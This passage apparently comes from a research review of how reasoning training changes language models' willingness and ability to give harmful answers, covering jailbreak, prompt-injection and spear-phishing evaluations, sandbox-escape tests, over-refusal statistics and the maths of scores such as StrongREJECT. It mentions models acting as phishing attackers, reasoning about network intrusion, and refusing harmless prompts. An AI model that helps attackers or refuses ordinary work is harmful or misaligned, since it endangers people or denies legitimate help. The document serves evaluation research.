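|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench, 5,694 requests | Safe responses | 52.9% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 51.6% | 70.1% |
| Help with cyberattacks, 377 requests | Safe responses | 27.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 7.4% | 80.9% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter, 500 requests | Safe responses | 70.4% | 43.2% | 82.2% | 49.6% | 95.4% |
| Phishing, 200 conversations | Conversations without an attack | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
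| Jailbreaks, 810 prompts | Attack success rate | 82.1% | 74.6% | 84.6% | 73.9% | 56.6% |
| Prompt injection, 251 cases | Attack success rate | 25.1% | 39.0% | 34.3% | 40.2% | 15.5% |
| XSTest, 250 harmless prompts | Fully answered | 96.8% | 94.8% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.8% |

AIR-Bench covers 314 kinds of risk taken from government regulations and company policies. The prompt injection test has little to do with a model's willingness to answer harmful requests, because the attacker plants instructions in the material the model is working on.

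To measure ability, Zhou and colleagues compared responses only to the AIR-Bench requests that both models in a pair had answered unsafely, since otherwise the two models might have been answering requests of different difficulty. They used two reward models, ArmoRM and QRM, which score attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and averaged two helpfulness attributes to get the rating. In both pairs, the reasoning model received higher ratings overall. They also observed that its answers were usually more detailed and more structured.

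These ratings measure how helpful a model's unsafe answers are, separately from how often it gives them. R1 gave safe responses to more of the AIR-Bench requests than V3 did (51.6% against 38.8%), but its unsafe answers were rated as more helpful. R1-70b gave fewer safe responses than Llama 3.3 (46.0% against 52.9%), and its unsafe answers were also rated as more helpful.

R1 was less safe than V3 in two cyber tests. It gave about half as many safe responses to requests for help with cyberattacks (7.4% against 14.6%). In the code interpreter test, which checks whether a model will run malicious code or try to escape a restricted environment, it scored 49.6% against V3's 82.2%. R1 was more than 50 points behind V3 in the part of that test on social engineering (manipulating people). R1-70b also did worse than Llama 3.3 in both cyber tests. A general loss of the ability to refuse doesn't explain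 these results, because on XSTest, whose prompts look unsafe but aren't, R1 and R1-70b fully answered slightly fewer prompts than V3 and Llama 3.3, respectively.

The chains of thought were less safe than the final answers in all four tests where Zhou and colleagues scored both. The gap was widest on jailbreaks, where 33.2% of R1's answers were safe but only 18.9% of its chains of thought were. In one of their examples, the model described ways to get into a computer network while reasoning and then refused in its answer.

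### The phishing simulation

In spear phishing, an attacker writes to a chosen person and tries to get them to reveal information or install malicious software. Zhou and colleagues had each model play the attacker in a conversation with another language model, which played a victim with a profession, interests and a writing style. Llama 3.3 then graded the attacker's persuasion, rapport and argumentation from 0 to 5.

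| Model | Persuasion | Rapport | Argumentation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 2.12 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 1.61 |
| R1-70b | 2.31 | 1.68 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.58 | 1.70 | 2.23 | 2.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.78 | 1.86 | 3.03 | 2.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The average score rose from 1.61 to 1.96 in the Llama pair and from 2.17 to 2.89 in the DeepSeek pair. Willingness explains very little of the increases, because nearly every open model complied. V3 and R1 both attacked in all 200 conversations, so the difference of 0.72 must come from how they conducted the attacks. Llama 3.3 held back in eight of its 200 conversations (4%). If those eight scored zero, its average in the other 192 was about 1.68, so most of the gap to R1-70b remains.

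o3-mini's score of 0.15 is low for a different reason, which is that it rarely attempted an attack. It attacked in only 5% of its conversations, usually refused at the start, and in some of the remaining cases broke off an attack it had begun. If all the conversations without an attack scored zero, the ten with one averaged about 3.0, slightly above R1's 2.89. Ten conversations are too few to rank the two models, but enough to show that the 0.15 is not evidence of poor phishing skill. Zhou and colleagues treat o3-mini's score as not comparable for this reason.

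R1 scored 1.20 higher than V3 on persuasion but only 0.16 higher on rapport, whereas R1-70b gained most in rapport. Reasoning training doesn't seem to have added the same skill in both pairs, though with one model of each kind this could be chance.

The phishing scores are probably better evidence of ability than the AIR-Bench ratings, because fluent, confident writing is part of the skill in phishing, whereas it can hide errors in a chemical procedure. The main weakness is that the victim and the grader were both language models, so the scores may not hold for human victims. Llama 3.3 also graded its own attacks, although any preference for its own style would have narrowed R1-70b's lead.

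In its account of R1, DeepSeek warns that jailbreaks can produce dangerous content and that the model's stronger reasoning gives plans "with better operational feasibility and executability". This is consistent with the results of Zhou and colleagues, but DeepSeek presents it as an ethical concern, not a test result.

### What a reward model may reward

The AIR-Bench ratings depend on reward models, which have known biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists a preference for long responses regardless of helpfulness, and possible preferences for bold text and exclamation marks. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds bullet lists and jargon, which can make an answer look expert without making it more useful. Experiments cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found that reward models score an otherwise identical response higher when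 it expresses more confidence, and that they can penalise a hedged correct answer relative to a confident wrong one.

Zhou and colleagues noticed that the reasoning models' answers were more detailed and more structured. They don't describe correcting the ratings for length or format, so some of the higher ratings may be due to presentation.

The difference shouldn't all be attributed to length, though. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that part of the link between length and reward is genuine, because longer answers often contain more information. It also cites a finding that the effect of length levels off after roughly 100 tokens. If that holds for ArmoRM and QRM, extra length would have added little to the score of an answer that was already several hundred tokens long.

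Researchers can separate length from correctness when they know the right answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this with school mathematics problems, using wrong answers of about 184 words, correct answers of about 171, and wordier versions of the correct answers at about 477. A reward model without a length bias should score both correct versions above the wrong one. Applying this design to AIR-Bench would require someone to establish which harmful answers are correct, and no expert checked the answers in Zhou and colleagues' comparison for correctness. The reward models can't replace an expert's check, because both are built on Llama models with 8 billion parameters and were rating answers from models many times larger.

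Much of the improvement in R1's reward-model ratings may come from training on preferences rather than from reasoning RL. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 from the same pretrained model, but R1's last round of training also rewarded responses that a reward model rated as helpful. In that round, R1's result on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares answers to ordinary requests, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its accuracy on competition mathematics rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The Llama pair is a cleaner comparison because distillation is the only step between the two models, but R1-70b still learned to imitate R1's way of writing answers along with its reasoning.

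### Answers checked for correctness

Harmful answers are difficult to check directly, so *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses harmless questions with known answers instead. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) checks the harmful answers themselves. It counts an answer as successful only if the answer is relevant to the request, factually correct, in a workable order, and complete enough to use. These criteria are close to the four parts of quality above.

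Their method, SEAV, splits an answer into steps and searches the web for evidence on each one. To check the order, it shuffles the steps, has a language model work out which steps must come before others, and compares the result with the original order. A language model then combines the findings into a score from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a fully usable answer), and any score above 0.25 counts as a success. Checking 1,000 answers costs about $200.

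Wu and colleagues tested SEAV and five other judges on 154 of the deliberately wrong answers that Panfilov and colleagues had collected, and on 262 answers that people had labelled as successful or unsuccessful. JADES, one of the five, splits a request into smaller questions and grades the answer to each. All six judges ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

| Judge | Deliberately wrong answers classed as successes | Agreement with human labels |
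|---|---|---|
| Language model | 57.8% | 87.0% |
| Language model with web search | 57.1% | 86.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 92.0% |
| JADES | 79.2% | 81.3% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 84.0% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 91.6% |

StrongREJECT agreed with people more often than any other judge, but it accepted almost every fake. A judge can therefore do very well on ordinary answers and still be nearly useless against convincing wrong ones. Giving a judge web search alone made almost no difference. SEAV did best but still accepted 42.2% of the fakes. Some of the fakes it accepted may be less wrong than intended, because nobody independently checked each one.

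StrongREJECT's verdicts also depend little on the order of steps. Wu and colleagues rearranged the steps in 137 harmless sets of instructions from wikiHow so that at least one came too early. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on 1.5% of the instructions it had accepted in their original order, while SEAV changed its verdict on 61.0% of those it had accepted.

Wu and colleagues used SEAV to recheck 245 answers sampled from four earlier collections, all labelled as successful jailbreaks. SEAV rejected 58 of them, just under a quarter. It rejected 51.0% of the answers from one collection, 34.7% from another and 22.1% from a third, but none of the 77 from the fourth. All the sampled answers had several steps, and so more chances for error, and the researchers had no expert to settle disagreements between SEAV and the original labels.

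A correct answer may still lack the detail needed to use it. A follow-up check used a language model to judge whether answers contained specifics such as quantities, dimensions or named materials. Specifics appeared in 85.7% of the deliberately wrong answers and 44.6% of the answers in the human-labelled set, so specificity can't serve as a sign of correctness.

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) gives the judge a reference outline of what a real answer would contain. It sorts responses into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and successes, which separates failed attempts to answer from refusals. Without the outline, the judge overestimated how many attacks had succeeded.

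These checks show how far ratings can be inflated, but none compares a reasoning model with the chat model it came from. R1's ratings could be more inflated than V3's, because more capable models write more convincing errors. They could also be less inflated, because reasoning training makes models more accurate in science and programming and could easily make their harmful answers in those subjects more accurate too. Running SEAV on Zhou and colleagues' matched AIR-Bench answers would do much to settle this.

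### Thinking on and thinking off

The earlier test of DeepSeek-V3.1 avoided the differences in training between V3 and R1 by comparing one model's answers with and without a chain of thought.

In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared answers with and without thinking from Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, using 1,128 harmful requests. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for risk and, separately, for how feasible it would be to carry out. Thinking increased the risk in the smallest model. In mid-sized models, it made answers less risky and less feasible, and the models refused more often. In the largest model, thinking raised the risk again, which Gao and colleagues attribute to a tendency to help with everything, which makes unsafe answers more actionable.

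*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that, on 2,000 harmful requests, thinking raised the share of harmful answers in Qwen3 models of every size, and most of all in the largest. The two studies' results match for the smallest and largest models but conflict for the mid-sized ones. The studies used different requests and judges, either of which could explain the conflict. The second study measured only how often answers were harmful, so it doesn't show whether thinking made harmful answers more useful.

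The feasibility rating in *SafeRBench* should be closer to ability, but Gao and colleagues don't report excluding refusals from it, so the lower feasibility in mid-sized models may simply come from more refusals. The rating also ignores ethics, so practical advice on a safe alternative could score well. DeepSeek-R1's answers, for example, averaged only 22.9 out of 100 for risk but 52.1 for feasibility.

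The distilled R1 models can be used to check the feasibility rating because they almost never refused explicitly. At every size from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, at least 94% of their answers contained no refusal phrase. If feasibility tracked ability, it should have risen clearly with size, but it was 53.4 for the smallest model, peaked at 58.0 at 14 billion parameters, and was 54.5 for the largest. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is very unlikely to be nearly as good at planning a crime as one with 70 billion. Either the rating misses a lot of what makes an answer useful, or the larger models avoided harmful content without openly refusing, which would fit the fall in average risk from 67.6 to 40.6.

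*SafeRBench* also found that models that wrote longer responses with longer sentences tended to give slightly safer answers. Across its 19 models, a measure combining whole-response length and sentence length had a correlation of about −0.53 with the risk of the answer.

Panfilov and colleagues tested whether thinking made models in the Qwen3 family more likely to write deliberately fake harmful answers, and found no significant effect. Such an effect would make comparisons between thinking and non-thinking modes even harder to interpret.

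A reasoning model keeps some effects of its reasoning training when thinking is turned off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still reasoned in its answers to mathematics problems with thinking off, though its output was about a quarter as long as with thinking on. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the direct mode of such models as a softened form of thinking. If reasoning training taught the model to write better harmful answers, some of the improvement would probably remain with thinking off, so comparing the two modes would understate the improvement.

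### Separate mechanisms for answering and refusing

In Zhou and colleagues' results, R1 could be more cautious than V3 on AIR-Bench and still more helpful when it did answer. This is easier to understand if a model uses different mechanisms to refuse requests and to produce harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for this separation in the weights of Llama and Qwen chat models.

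Orgad and colleagues took harmful responses from a jailbroken copy of each model and gave every weight W the score W × ∂L/∂W, where L is the loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to write the response. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful response less likely. They set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

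The researchers removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters. This sharply reduced harmfulness scores under strong jailbreaks, while performance on most other tasks changed little. The pruned models could still recognise a harmful request, refuse it and explain its dangers. Removing weights chosen for one kind of harm, such as malicious software, also reduced harmful answers of other kinds, such as hate speech.

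The pruned models became more cautious, even about some harmless financial questions, but refusal alone does not explain their results. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal and repeated the test, the pruned models often produced incoherent text in response to harmful requests. They had therefore lost something they needed to write a harmful answer, apart from any change in willingness.

The models had not lost the underlying knowledge, since fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues also say that the weights they removed are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, because a model reduced to those weights alone can't function. Most of what makes a harmful answer correct and complete must lie in the general knowledge and skills the model uses for everything else. Reasoning training improves many of those skills, possibly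 without changing how often the model refuses.

That last step is an inference, because the main models in the study had no reasoning training. Orgad and colleagues followed one family, OLMo3-7B, through successive stages of training and found that the separation emerged gradually and grew most clearly after preference training. In the early stages, it depended largely on refusal and disappeared when they disabled refusal. The separation therefore comes partly from safety training, and a reasoning model made without that training may not have it.

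## How a single harmfulness score mixes willingness and ability

Most safety tests do not report refusals and answer quality separately. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Of these papers, 66 included an attack success rate (ASR) and 21 included a harm score, but only four reported a refusal rate. In the other papers, how well readers can tell willingness from ability depends on the scoring rule.

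### Four ways to score the same responses

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 harmful requests. An error-free judge rates the usefulness of 20 answers at 0.25 and of the other 20 at 0.75, so the compliance rate (p) is 40% and the average answer quality (q) is 0.5. Reasoning training might double p, so that the model answers 80 requests with the same mix of ratings, or double q, so that it answers the same 40 requests and every answer is rated 1.

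| Scoring rule | Before training | If p doubles | If q doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal string matching | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Binary label, unsafe at a rating of 3 or more | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Binary label, unsafe only at a rating of 5 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Average rating from 1 to 5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| StrongREJECT score | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Refusals get a 1 on the scale from 1 to 5, and usefulness values of 0.25, 0.75 and 1 correspond to ratings of 2, 4 and 5.

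Refusal string matching is the simplest rule. A program searches each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the response as a success if it finds none. In the table, this is the only rule whose score depends on p but not q. It can miscount real responses, though. The 37 phrases that Wan and colleagues took from earlier work include "never" and "is not", which could easily appear in a complete harmful answer. Gibberish contains no refusal phrase and counts as a success, so a large loss of ability can look like a rise in willingness.

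*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests per model. Judged by string matching, the translation-based kind succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), the best result of the eight. A language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria counted only four successes (2.7%), the worst result. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. Nobody had validated the language-model judge in this setting, so 2.7% may not be exactly right, but those 31 responses were clearly not harmful answers.

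With a binary label, a classifier or language model judges whether each response is unsafe. The result depends on both p and q, because a response is labeled unsafe only if the model attempts the request and the judge finds the answer harmful enough. In one example from Wan and colleagues, a model asked for fake news wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered car and pointed out that it was false. The model attempted the request, but its answer was nearly useless for deceiving anyone. Two judges can both understand such a response correctly and still disagree about whether it is unsafe.

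Ratings from 1 to 5 keep more information about each answer, but their average still depends on both p and q. If refusals get a 1, the average is 1 + 4pq. Because the scale starts at 1, doubling p or q in the table raises the average only from 1.8 to 2.6.

The wording of the levels can also make a score depend more on willingness or on ability. In *GradShield* (2026), a response gets a 4 if it expresses willingness to follow a harmful instruction, even without any specific harmful information, and a 5 if it carries the instruction out. A model that switches from clearly refusing to only expressing willingness gains three of the four available points, even if it has no ability to carry out the instructions. At the other extreme, one prompt that Wan and colleagues reproduce has the judge rate only how harmful a text is. The judge never sees the request, so it can't tell whether the model did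 what the user wanted.

### The StrongREJECT formula

The StrongREJECT rule of Souly and colleagues gives each response this score:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The judge sets "refused" to 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, then rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5. Subtracting 1 from each rating and dividing by 4 rescales it to between 0 and 1 before it goes into the formula.

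For example, an answer with a specificity of 4 and a convincingness of 5 has rescaled ratings of (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75 and (5 − 1)/4 = 1, which average 0.875. The model did not refuse, so the first factor is 1 and the final score is 0.875. If the judge had marked the response as a refusal, the score would have been 0 regardless of the two ratings.

Souly and colleagues chose their criteria by testing ten, including how articulate, comprehensive and useful a response was, on 15 of their prompts. They kept the two that most consistently predicted their own scores for the responses. They set refusals to zero because a model that answers a different, irrelevant question may otherwise get high ratings.

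The average over a whole test has a simple structure. Suppose a model receives n requests and answers m of them. Refusals add nothing to the total, so the average score S is the sum of the m answers' scores divided by n. Multiplying and dividing by m gives:

S = (m / n) × (sum of the answers' scores / m) = p × q

When refusals score zero, a model's average harmfulness score is exactly the share of requests it answered multiplied by the average score of those answers.

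A model with p = 0.20 and q = 0.90 has the same score, 0.18, as a model with p = 0.36 and q = 0.50. The score sets a lower limit on both factors, since neither can be greater than 1. If the score is 0.9, p and q must each be at least 0.9, but if it is 0.18, each could be anything from 0.18 to 1. Low scores are therefore the hardest to interpret, and models with reasonable safety training usually get low scores on plain requests.

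Researchers have used the same score to measure both willingness and ability. Yamaguchi and colleagues call it a compliance score, while Orgad and colleagues use it to measure a model's capability to generate harmful responses. Neither label is very misleading in these studies. The opening sentences that Yamaguchi and colleagues compared led to averages close to 0 or 1, which leave little ambiguity, and Orgad and colleagues measured refusals and coherence separately. Without a refusal count, an average of 0.4 could reflect either limited willingness or limited ability.

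### Failed attempts that count as refusals

The p in a StrongREJECT score differs slightly from the compliance rate because some failed attempts count as refusals. Under the rubric, the judge should mark a response as a refusal if it contains nothing relevant to the request, or no specific information that would help with it.

Suppose a model attempts 50 of 100 requests. Ten of its answers are worthless and score 0, and the other 40 have an average score of 0.75. If every attempt counts, the attempt rate p is 0.50 and the average score per attempt q is 0.60. Under the StrongREJECT rubric, the ten worthless answers count as refusals, so p is 0.40 and q is 0.75. The overall score S, which is p times q, is 0.30 either way.

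This matters when researchers use the refusal field alone, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) does to calculate a refusal rate. In the example, the rate would be 60%, although the model declined only 50% of requests. If training then made the ten worthless answers slightly useful, the rate would fall to 50% even though the model was no more willing to answer.

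*LJ-Bench* (2026), which tests models on harmful requests based on US crimes, reports low harmfulness scores for Gemma-2B, a small model. The low scores could mean that it refused or that it couldn't write a detailed answer. Depending on the attack, between 62.9% and 92.4% of its responses got the lowest rating. The paper treats these as refusals, but some could be failed attempts. More persuasively, when Gemma-2B did answer, its instructions were about as specific as those of larger models, so a lack of ability probably wasn't the main reason for its low scores.

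### Splitting a change in the score

If a test reports p and q before and after reasoning training, readers can estimate how much of the change in S came from each. Suppose p rises from 0.20 to 0.50 and q from 0.50 to 0.80. S then rises by 0.30, from 0.10 to 0.40.

One way to divide the increase is to multiply the change in each factor by the average of the other:

change in S = (change in p) × (average q) + (change in q) × (average p)

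The average q is 0.65 and the average p is 0.35. Willingness therefore contributes 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195, and ability contributes 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105. The two parts always add up to the full change.

The split depends on this choice of weights, however. Other choices are just as valid arithmetically:

| Weighting | From willingness | From ability |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other factor | 0.195 | 0.105 |
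| Change p first, then q | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Change q first, then p | 0.240 | 0.060 |

If p changes first, the new answers have the old quality, and the later improvement applies to all 50 answers. If q changes first, the improvement applies to only the original 20 answers, and the new ones have the higher quality. The order therefore determines whether p or q is credited with 0.09 of the increase, which is the change in p multiplied by the change in q. This part exists only because both factors rose. Averaging the two orders divides it equally between p and q, which is a reasonable convention, but no measurement could show that it is correct.

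Ratios avoid the problem because they don't depend on which change is counted first. In the example, p became 2.5 times as large and q became 1.6 times as large, so S became 4 times as large. The ratios can't be calculated if the model refused everything before training.

If conversations without an attack scored zero in the phishing simulation by Zhou and colleagues, the averaging method attributes about 0.07 of the 0.35 gap between Llama 3.3 and R1-70b to willingness and 0.28 to ability. The weighting hardly matters here, because p rose only from 0.96 to 1. It would matter more in most tests of plain harmful requests. In those tests, the split would also treat any change in q as a change in ability, even though the model answered different requests before and after training.

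### Binary labels and their thresholds

A binary label depends on a model's ability as well as on whether it complies. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 requests both before and after reasoning training, and a judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 and labels those rated 3 or more as unsafe.

| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 40 | 40 |
| Answer rated 1 | 10 | 0 |
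| Answer rated 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Answer rated 3 | 20 | 15 |
| Answer rated 4 | 10 | 25 |
| Answer rated 5 | 0 | 15 |

After training, 55 answers reach the threshold, up from 30, so the ASR rises from 30% to 55%, even though the model refuses exactly as many requests as before. A reader who treated the ASR as a measure of willingness would wrongly conclude that the model had lost much of its safety training.

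The ASR is also a product, of p and the share of answers that pass the threshold. In the table, p stays at 0.60 while that share rises from 0.50 to about 0.92.

A low threshold makes the ASR follow p more closely, while a high one makes it more sensitive to ability. Yong and Bach counted every answer above the lowest rating, and by that standard the ASR in the table would rise only from 50% to 60%. Qi and colleagues reported the share of responses with the top rating, which in the table would rise from 0% to 15%. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses two thresholds on the StrongREJECT score, counting anything above 0 as a failure and using 0.5 to mark greater severity.

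Wan and colleagues measured how the threshold affects the attack success rate (ASR) on real responses. With one judge's ratings from 1 to 5, the ASR was 4.6% at a threshold of 3 and 1.3% when only the top rating counted. Another judge scored from 0 to 10, and its ASR stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every threshold they tried, because nearly all its scores were close to one end of the scale. The threshold therefore matters most when a judge gives many middling ratings.

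A threshold can also exaggerate or hide a change in ability. If 25 of 60 answers improved from a rating of 2 to 3, the ASR would rise by 25 percentage points, but q would rise by only 0.10. If 30 answers improved from 3 to 5, q would rise by 0.25 and the ASR wouldn't change. The second case is more worrying for reasoning models, because a model whose answers were already passable could become much more useful to an attacker without raising the published ASR.

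### How StrongREJECT compares with human ratings

Souly and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human ratings on 1,361 responses. The responses came from four models and 17 kinds of jailbreak, applied to 60 of the 313 forbidden prompts. They included Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, because the other three models gave too few harmful answers for a useful comparison. Five people rated each response, and Souly and colleagues used the median rating, rescaled to 0–1, as the correct score.

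In the table, bias is a judge's average score minus the average human score. The average error measures how far off the judge's scores were, whether too high or too low. The last column shows how well the judge's ranking of the jailbreaks used against GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Bias | Average error, all responses | Average error, responses people rated above 0 | Agreement on ranking |
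|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with the criteria of Qi and colleagues | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

String matching overestimated harmfulness by almost half the scale, while the StrongREJECT rubric was nearly unbiased. String matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues attribute the bias of most earlier judges to an emphasis on willingness, which led to high scores for responses in which the model was willing to help but gave no useful information.

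The comparison supports S better than it supports q. A small bias can come from errors that cancel out, and most of the responses were easy to score. The error figures imply that people rated only about a quarter of the responses above zero, and the rubric's average score on the harmless ones was 0.039. On responses that people rated above zero, which are roughly the ones that determine q, the average error was 0.196, or about a fifth of the scale. Averaging over many answers would remove random errors but not a consistent preference for one model's style.

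### Two limits for measuring ability

The first limit is that a convincing answer may be wrong, like the deliberate fakes that StrongREJECT accepted in tests by Wu and colleagues. Good agreement with human ratings doesn't remove the problem, because people can also mistake a false answer for a true one. Wan and colleagues noticed this while labelling responses. An annotator who can program can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

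The second limit is that Souly and colleagues kept the forbidden prompts simple enough for moderately capable models to answer. This lets researchers publish the answers without giving away dangerous information that is hard to find, but it leaves a capable model little room to improve on them. If q is 0.95 before reasoning training, it can rise by at most 0.05, even if the model has become far better at problems that need an expert.

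Older chat models seem to have been close to this ceiling. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on three models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the most effective jailbreak for each prompt, all three models averaged at least 0.95. Taking the highest of 37 scores also favors scores that the judge set too high, so the true averages are probably lower. Still, the results suggest that most of these prompts are not difficult for a model that is willing to answer them.

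For capable models, a large rise in the StrongREJECT score on these prompts is more likely to come from greater willingness to answer than from greater ability. A stable q on the same prompts is only weak evidence that ability has not improved, because few of the prompts are hard enough to show an improvement. Measuring one requires harder requests, whose answers researchers are least able to publish.

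### Objections to the attack success rate

Mixing p and q is only one problem with the ASR. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of ASRs don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, given a definition of success and a population of harmful requests. A comparison is sound if the two ASRs estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and estimate them accurately.

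Judge errors can break the second condition. If α is the true share of successes, the expected ASR is:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two models succeed exactly half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The expected ASR is 0.46 for one model and 0.60 for the other, so the judge must accept 76% of successes and 16% of failures from the first model, and 90% and 30% from the second.

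Reasoning training could plausibly raise the attack success rate (ASR) without making a model more willing to comply or its answers more useful. If the reasoning model's failed answers are longer and better organised than the original model's, a judge may accept more of them.

Wan and colleagues found that the choice of judge can reverse which of two models looks safer. They applied eight judging methods to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama chat models under one kind of attack. Their single annotator's labels put the attack's success rate at 4.2% against Llama 2 and 5.0% against Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look safer, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes it look less safe. Of these two differences, only the moderation tool's was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The tool flagged 34 Llama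 3 responses that the annotator had not counted as successful attacks. String matching identified 32 of them as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, so the tool seems to have flagged responses merely for mentioning a bomb.

The number of attempts also changes what an ASR estimates. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one published comparison allowed that many responses per request for its own method and only one for the rival method. Other studies require an attack to succeed repeatedly on the same prompt, which removes prompts on which it succeeded by chance. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that the ASR can drop sharply under this requirement.

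*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows that repeating requests can change the result without any change to the model. Llama 2 answered none of 50 undisguised requests when it had one attempt at each. After 100 attempts at each, every request had at least one response with no refusal phrase, and half of the requests counted as successes under the StrongREJECT criteria. A rough check by hand gave 42%. Any comparison of a model before and after reasoning training therefore has to use the same number of attempts.

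*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), a paper under review, objects that a model can get a perfect attack success rate (ASR) of zero by refusing everything. It instead subtracts the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the refusal rate on harmful ones, so a model that refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless ones scores 1. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96% of harmful prompts but also 49% of harmless ones. Among 17 models, it ranked third by refusals of harmful prompts and sixteenth by the new measure.

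Like S, this measure combines two quantities and can hide differences in either. It subtracts a model's refusal rate on harmless prompts from its refusal rate on harmful ones. DeepSeek-V3 refused 78% of harmful prompts and 23% of harmless ones, for a score of 0.55. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused 65% and 8%, for a score of 0.57. The scores are almost equal, but p, the share of harmful prompts not refused, was 22% for V3 and 35% for the distilled model. R1 itself refused 85% of harmful prompts, so on this test it was less willing than V3 to answer them.

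That last result is hard to reconcile with *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, where a classifier flagged 30.0% of R1's responses as harmful, because a model that attempts 15% of requests cannot give harmful answers to 30% of them. Both tests took requests from HarmBench but used different samples and judges, so combining p from one with the ASR from the other would give a meaningless estimate of answer quality.

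### When to use a combined score

The combined score S is the right measure of how much useful harmful content a model would produce in total. If 1,000 people each sent a model one request like those in the test, the total usefulness of the answers would be about 1,000 × S. Using only the answer rate p would overstate the harm from a model that answers often but badly, while using only the answer quality q would do the same for one that answers well but rarely.

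Multiplying suits this purpose better than averaging because a high value on one measure can't make up for failure on another. For example, S is zero for a model that refuses everything, however capable it is. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence against attempts to remove a model's refusals, multiplies its measures for the same reason. S also stays the same whether a judge classes a worthless answer as a refusal or as a failed attempt, though that choice can change both p and q.

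A developer could therefore use S to check whether a new version of a model would give more harmful help than the old one when given the same requests. To explain any change, the developer also needs p, q and the number of answers behind q. The most useful format is a table like the one above, with the number of refusals, partial refusals and answers at each rating. Readers can calculate p, q, S and the ASR at any threshold from those counts.

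StrongREJECT's refusal field combines whether the model attempted the request with whether the answer was useful, so the judge should score these separately. If researchers use different judges for refusal and harm, they should also report how many responses both judges flagged, because the same response can count toward both rates. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found some responses that one judge classed as a refusal and the other as harmful.

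Wan and colleagues recommend that papers state whether a response counts as successful when it does what the request asked, or only when it could also cause harm. They also ask papers to report the judge's prompt, model version and threshold, and to check the judge against a small sample labelled by people. Chouldechova and colleagues want the judge's accuracy reported separately for each model, which for reasoning training means labelling responses from both the original model and the trained one. Papers should also report the refusal rate on harmless prompts, since a model can lower p by refusing more requests of every kind.

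## Comparing answers when two models refuse different requests

Publishing the compliance rate (p) next to answer quality (q) does not fully separate willingness from ability, because q is an average over only the requests the model answered. If reasoning training changes which requests the model answers, q can rise or fall without any answer getting better or worse.

### A falling average with better answers

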